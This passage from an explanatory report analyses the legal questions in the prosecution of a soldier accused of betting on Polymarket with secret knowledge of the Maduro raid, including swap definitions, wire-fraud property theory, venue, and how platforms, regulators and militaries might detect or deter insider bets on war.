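His lawyers also point out that he never told anyone about the operation. Prosecutors reply that he misused the information by trading on it, and said in a court filing that he had "monetized embezzled information," according to ABC News' *Soldier charged over Polymarket trades seeks dismissal* (2026). On this theory, he is like a clerk who gambles with his employer's money, which is theft even if the clerk tells no one.

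The same laws could apply to a planner who moved the date of a strike to win a bet. His own recommendation would be nonpublic government information that he was using to trade. Prosecutors would have to prove only that he knew the date and bet on it, not that he changed it for money.

### Whether the bets were swaps

The first three charges apply only if Van Dyke traded swaps. The statute's definition of a swap includes a contract whose payout depends on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence." The CFTC argues that Maduro's removal was such an event because it could affect the prices of oil, Venezuelan government bonds and the bolívar, Venezuela's currency.

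At a hearing on 7 October, Daniela Manzi, the lawyer for a former special forces soldier who had bet on a prediction market, told Judge Margaret Garnett, "This is gambling, not hedging" (Fisher, 2026, *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet*). Manzi argued that a swap must have a direct connection to an economic outcome. Garnett asked her to consider Venezuela's oil wealth, and seemed to wonder whether bets on the wars in Iran and Ukraine would fall into the same category.

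The defence is reasonably worried about how far the definition of a swap extends, because almost any event could have some economic consequence. If a remote possibility is enough, a bet between friends on the Oscars might be a swap. But the fall of a president whose country depends on oil is far from a borderline case, and oil prices moved with the odds on Saddam Hussein's fall in 2002 and 2003.

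The jury will consider bets on four contracts, and the argument is weaker for some than for others. For example, a contract on whether Trump would invoke war powers is less obviously linked to prices than one on Maduro's removal. This may matter little, because nearly all of the profit came from the Maduro contract.

Other courts have disagreed about whether event contracts are swaps. In April 2026 a divided panel of the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that contracts on sport were probably swaps, since games have economic consequences for sponsors, broadcasters and local economies. A month earlier, a judge in Ohio had found that Kalshi had not shown its contracts to be swaps, and a judge in Michigan had held that Polymarket's were not, according to Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* (2026). Both states are in the Sixth Circuit. Prosecutors in the Van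 Dyke case say that contracts on Maduro's capture "are inherently economic" and would be swaps even under that circuit's test, according to Tupikova's *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps* (2026).

Like the prosecutors, Polymarket has argued that its contracts are swaps, which it did in Michigan to keep state gambling law from applying to them. If Van Dyke's lawyers defeat that argument, Polymarket, which says it reported him, could have a weaker case in its disputes with the states. The CFTC could also lose authority over event contracts unrelated to war.

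The CFTC's civil case, before a different judge, Andrew Carter, depends on the same question, because all three of the agency's claims require the contracts to be swaps. Van Dyke's lawyers told Carter in July that they intended to seek dismissal because "geopolitical bets" are not swaps, according to DeFi Rate's *CFTC's First Event-Contract Insider Trading Lawsuit Challenged*. The CFTC needs to show only that its account is more likely true than not, a lower standard of proof than the prosecutors must meet. That would help it if jurors in the criminal trial doubted that Van Dyke used the secret, but not if Carter ruled that the contracts were outside the commodities law.

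### Whether a military secret is property

Prosecutors can prove wire fraud without showing that a bet was a swap, but they must show a scheme to obtain money or property. In this case the alleged property is the secret itself. Three decisions of the Second Circuit, whose rulings bind the court in Manhattan, point in different directions:

- In 1979, in *Girard*, it treated information about the informants of the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) as property.
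- In 2022, in *Blaszczak*, it held that a government health agency's plans to change its payment rates were not property, although the agency kept them confidential and they could move markets.
- In 2025, in *Chastain*, it overturned the conviction of an employee of OpenSea, an online marketplace for digital collectibles. He had bought items that he knew the company was about to feature on its homepage. The court held that a company's confidential information is property only if it has commercial value to the company.

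A plan for a raid looks most like the list of informants in *Girard*. It is valuable because it makes an operation possible, and the operation may fail if the plan leaks. In *Blaszczak* the court said *Girard* was still good law for this reason, calling the informants' details "inherently valuable law enforcement information." But the dissenting judge, Richard Sullivan, doubted that the two decisions were compatible.

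The indictment also alleges that the secret had "pecuniary value." This argument is weaker if it means only that a bettor could profit from the secret. The OpenSea employee also profited from his information, and the court still overturned his conviction. The Army does not conduct raids for profit, so it is hard to show that the plan had commercial value to its owner.

Garnett has let the wire fraud charge go to trial, but an appeals court could reconsider the question if the jury convicts Van Dyke. The unlawful monetary transaction charge, which concerns about $300,000, depends on the wire fraud. Van Dyke could therefore avoid conviction on all five charges because of two points of law, even if everyone agreed that he had bet on a raid he helped to plan. Garnett seemed unsympathetic to that outcome in October, when she said that the core of the alleged crime was an official's use of classified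 information and that "the swap is just part of it."

### Victims and the place of trial

Another of his lawyers, Zach Intrater, argued in October that the trades defrauded nobody, and asked, "Who does he pay restitution to?" In the prosecution's theory, the victim is the government, which trusted him with the information. The people who sold him Yes shares at about 7 cents also lost money, and the blockchain shows their wallets. But they had offered the shares to anyone at that price, so many would probably have lost the money to another buyer.

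The location of Van Dyke's trial is also in dispute. The US Constitution entitles defendants to a trial where the crime took place. ABC News' *Soldier who placed Polymarket bets on Maduro raid* (2026) reports that six days before the trial was due to start, his lawyer Teny Geragos told the judge that prosecutors had no evidence linking the alleged crimes to Manhattan. Van Dyke was stationed in North Carolina, used an offshore platform, and made trades that computers in many countries recorded.

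That objection will probably come up again in cases over crypto bets, but it is less serious than the others. The Supreme Court held in 2023 that when a court overturns a conviction because the trial took place in the wrong district, the government may generally try the defendant again elsewhere. Prosecutors can also avoid the dispute by bringing charges where the bettor lives.

### What soldiers and officials may do

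Van Dyke's lawyers may argue that he didn't know he was doing wrong because the military's policy on prediction markets was unclear when he allegedly placed his bets. In November they asked prosecutors for anything showing that he "was told or led to understand" what kinds of financial activity were allowed, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US soldier goes on trial over $400,000 Polymarket bets on Maduro raid*.

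A clear instruction would weaken this defence in future cases. In October 2026, nine months after the raid on Caracas, the Pentagon publicly warned its personnel against betting with inside information. A soldier who now bets on an operation will find it harder to say that nobody warned him. Warnings may also deter people who think of a small bet as harmless fun. They will have less effect on someone who knows he is breaking the law and expects to get away with it.

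An armed force could go further and forbid its members to bet on military events. Under the Eddie Murphy Rule, prosecutors must prove what a trader knew and that he used it, and in a case about a secret operation some of the evidence may be classified. Under a ban, a commander would only have to show that a soldier owned the account and placed the bet. The ban would also cover soldiers who know no secrets, but they would lose little if they could still bet on other events, such as football.

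Debevoise recommends that companies cover event contracts in their employee trading rules, define confidential information broadly, and train anyone who handles it, including contractors. The same advice suits government departments, since contractors and civilian analysts may know as much about an operation as the soldiers who carry it out.

An insider could still ask a relative or friend to bet for him. This is illegal, because the friend may not trade on stolen government information either, but investigators then have to link the wallet to the friend and the friend to the insider. An official could also trade oil futures instead. The Eddie Murphy Rule already covers oil futures, but a ban that mentioned only prediction markets would not.

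Senior officials pose a different problem because they may have influence over the people who would investigate them. The president's eldest son advises both Polymarket and Kalshi and has invested in Polymarket, and Trump's social media platform was preparing its own prediction market in April, according to CBS News' *U.S. soldier pleads not guilty to charges of gambling on Maduro raid* (2026). Trading rules do not address such interests, since a part-owner of a platform can profit from bets on war without placing any. The administration has supported the industry's growth, but these ties have not stopped its Justice Department from prosecuting Van Dyke, a soldier. It is less clear whether they would affect a case against someone close to the president.

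### What the platforms do

Garnett noted in October that all Polymarket users must agree not to bet on inside information. The company published stricter rules against insider trading in March 2026, two months after the raid. When prosecutors announced the charges in April, Polymarket called Van Dyke's arrest "proof the system works." The company says it had referred him to the Justice Department.

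The referral may well have helped investigators catch Van Dyke, but it did not keep the secret safe or stop the payout. He allegedly withdrew most of his winnings on the day of the raid, and he soon asked Polymarket to delete his account.

That request shows a weakness in the platform's own penalties. Closing an account is a serious threat to someone who bets every day, but not to a soldier with one secret, who has no further use for the account once he has been paid. On contracts about military operations, a platform could put more pressure on him by holding large winnings from new accounts for a few days while it checks who owns the account and where the money came from. Honest newcomers would have to wait too, but a delay harms them much less than a refusal to pay.

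Platforms have data that outside researchers lack. Debevoise expects regulators to look closely at how platforms use customers' identities, devices and internet addresses, links between wallets, and records of how staff handled earlier warnings. For example, three new wallets that buy the same contract on a strike may appear unrelated on the blockchain, but if all three connect from one phone, the platform can tell that they probably belong to one person.

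No platform has a list of people who hold military secrets. It can flag unusual bets, but many of those are placed by people with no secret information. Polymarket also has mixed incentives, because its reputation depends on accurate prices, and Gomez-Cram concluded that these come largely from a well-informed minority. A platform that drove away everyone who seemed to know too much would lose some lawful traders who are good at forecasting.

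Someone who wanted to avoid this surveillance could split his money into small bets, use another person's account or move to a platform that collects less information about its users. But small bets earn less, the account's owner could tell someone, and a platform with few customers may not have enough sellers.

### Names behind the accounts

On 23 November 2026 the CFTC announced a new rule on the data it receives about event contracts. The rule creates an alternative reporting system for certain "fully collateralized" contracts, according to the agency's statement in Crowdfund Insider's *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts* (2026). In a fully collateralised contract, the buyer and seller put up the whole possible payout in advance, so neither can owe more later.

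The CFTC's ordinary reports on futures focus on traders with large positions, who could distort a market or fail to pay their debts. An insider who stakes $33,000 poses little risk of either, but investigators need to know who he is. Registered exchanges will have to collect data on traders' identities from 29 January 2027.

Customers' identities are useful because the government can compare them with a list of people who knew about an operation. Suppose a screen flags 100 accounts for their bets on a raid, and 8 belong to insiders. If four of the insiders used their own names, the comparison would find those four. If each of the other 92 customers had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being on the list, the chance of matching any innocent person would be only about 9%. The matches would not prove that anyone had used a secret, but they would give investigators a short list and a good reason to ask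 for bank records.

The comparison would work only if the agencies cooperated, because the exchanges have the bettors' names and the armed forces have the names of the people who knew. Records that connect soldiers to their bets could also help a foreign intelligence service find people with access to secrets and a gambling problem, so whoever holds the data would have to protect it well.

The rule's greatest weakness is that it covers only exchanges the CFTC regulates, while most betting on war takes place offshore. The rule would have helped if Van Dyke had bet through an American exchange, but investigators still have to trace the money when someone bets on an offshore site.

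Such data can only help after a trade, so they cannot undo its effect on the price, though they may deter people who expect to be caught.

### Israel and other countries

In Israel, the charges against a reservist and a civilian over bets on classified plans include security offences and bribery. These charges do not depend on whether the bet was a financial contract or whether the secret had commercial value, questions that American prosecutors face. Van Dyke faces five charges, none of them for revealing classified information. Such a charge would be harder to prove because his purchases barely moved the price.

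American commanders have a similar option. Military law lets them punish soldiers for breaking orders or regulations, whatever a civilian court decides about swaps. A clear order against betting on operations would make this easier, but it would apply only to people under military law, and many who know about an operation are civilians.

Joint operations make enforcement harder. The United States and Israel attacked Iran together on 28 February 2026, so officials and soldiers in both countries could have known the date. An anonymous wallet that bet on it might belong to someone in either group, and each government would need the other's help to check a bettor's name against the other country's list of people who knew. If the bettor was an Israeli officer using Israel's secrets, the part of the Eddie Murphy Rule about federal employees would not apply to him, and Israel would have to decide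 whether to prosecute. Someone in a third country who learned the date might face no prosecution.

A government can also block a platform's website. A block may reduce gambling and keep soldiers from betting on impulse, but people can get around it by hiding their location, as Van Dyke allegedly did. It cannot stop foreigners from betting or an enemy from reading the prices. It also would not protect the people whose evidence settles the bets, such as those who map the front in Ukraine or report on missile strikes in Israel, because a bettor who wants a map or a news story changed may live anywhere.

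Laws against insider trading are least suited to a government that bets on its own plans. An officer who bets on those plans betrays his employer's trust, but a state that secretly buys Yes shares before its own attack, or as a bluff, would be using its own information, like a farmer who trades knowing that his crop has failed. American law also forbids manipulating the price of a swap, which could cover the bluff. But the CFTC would have to identify the buyer behind an anonymous wallet and then enforce a penalty against a foreign state.
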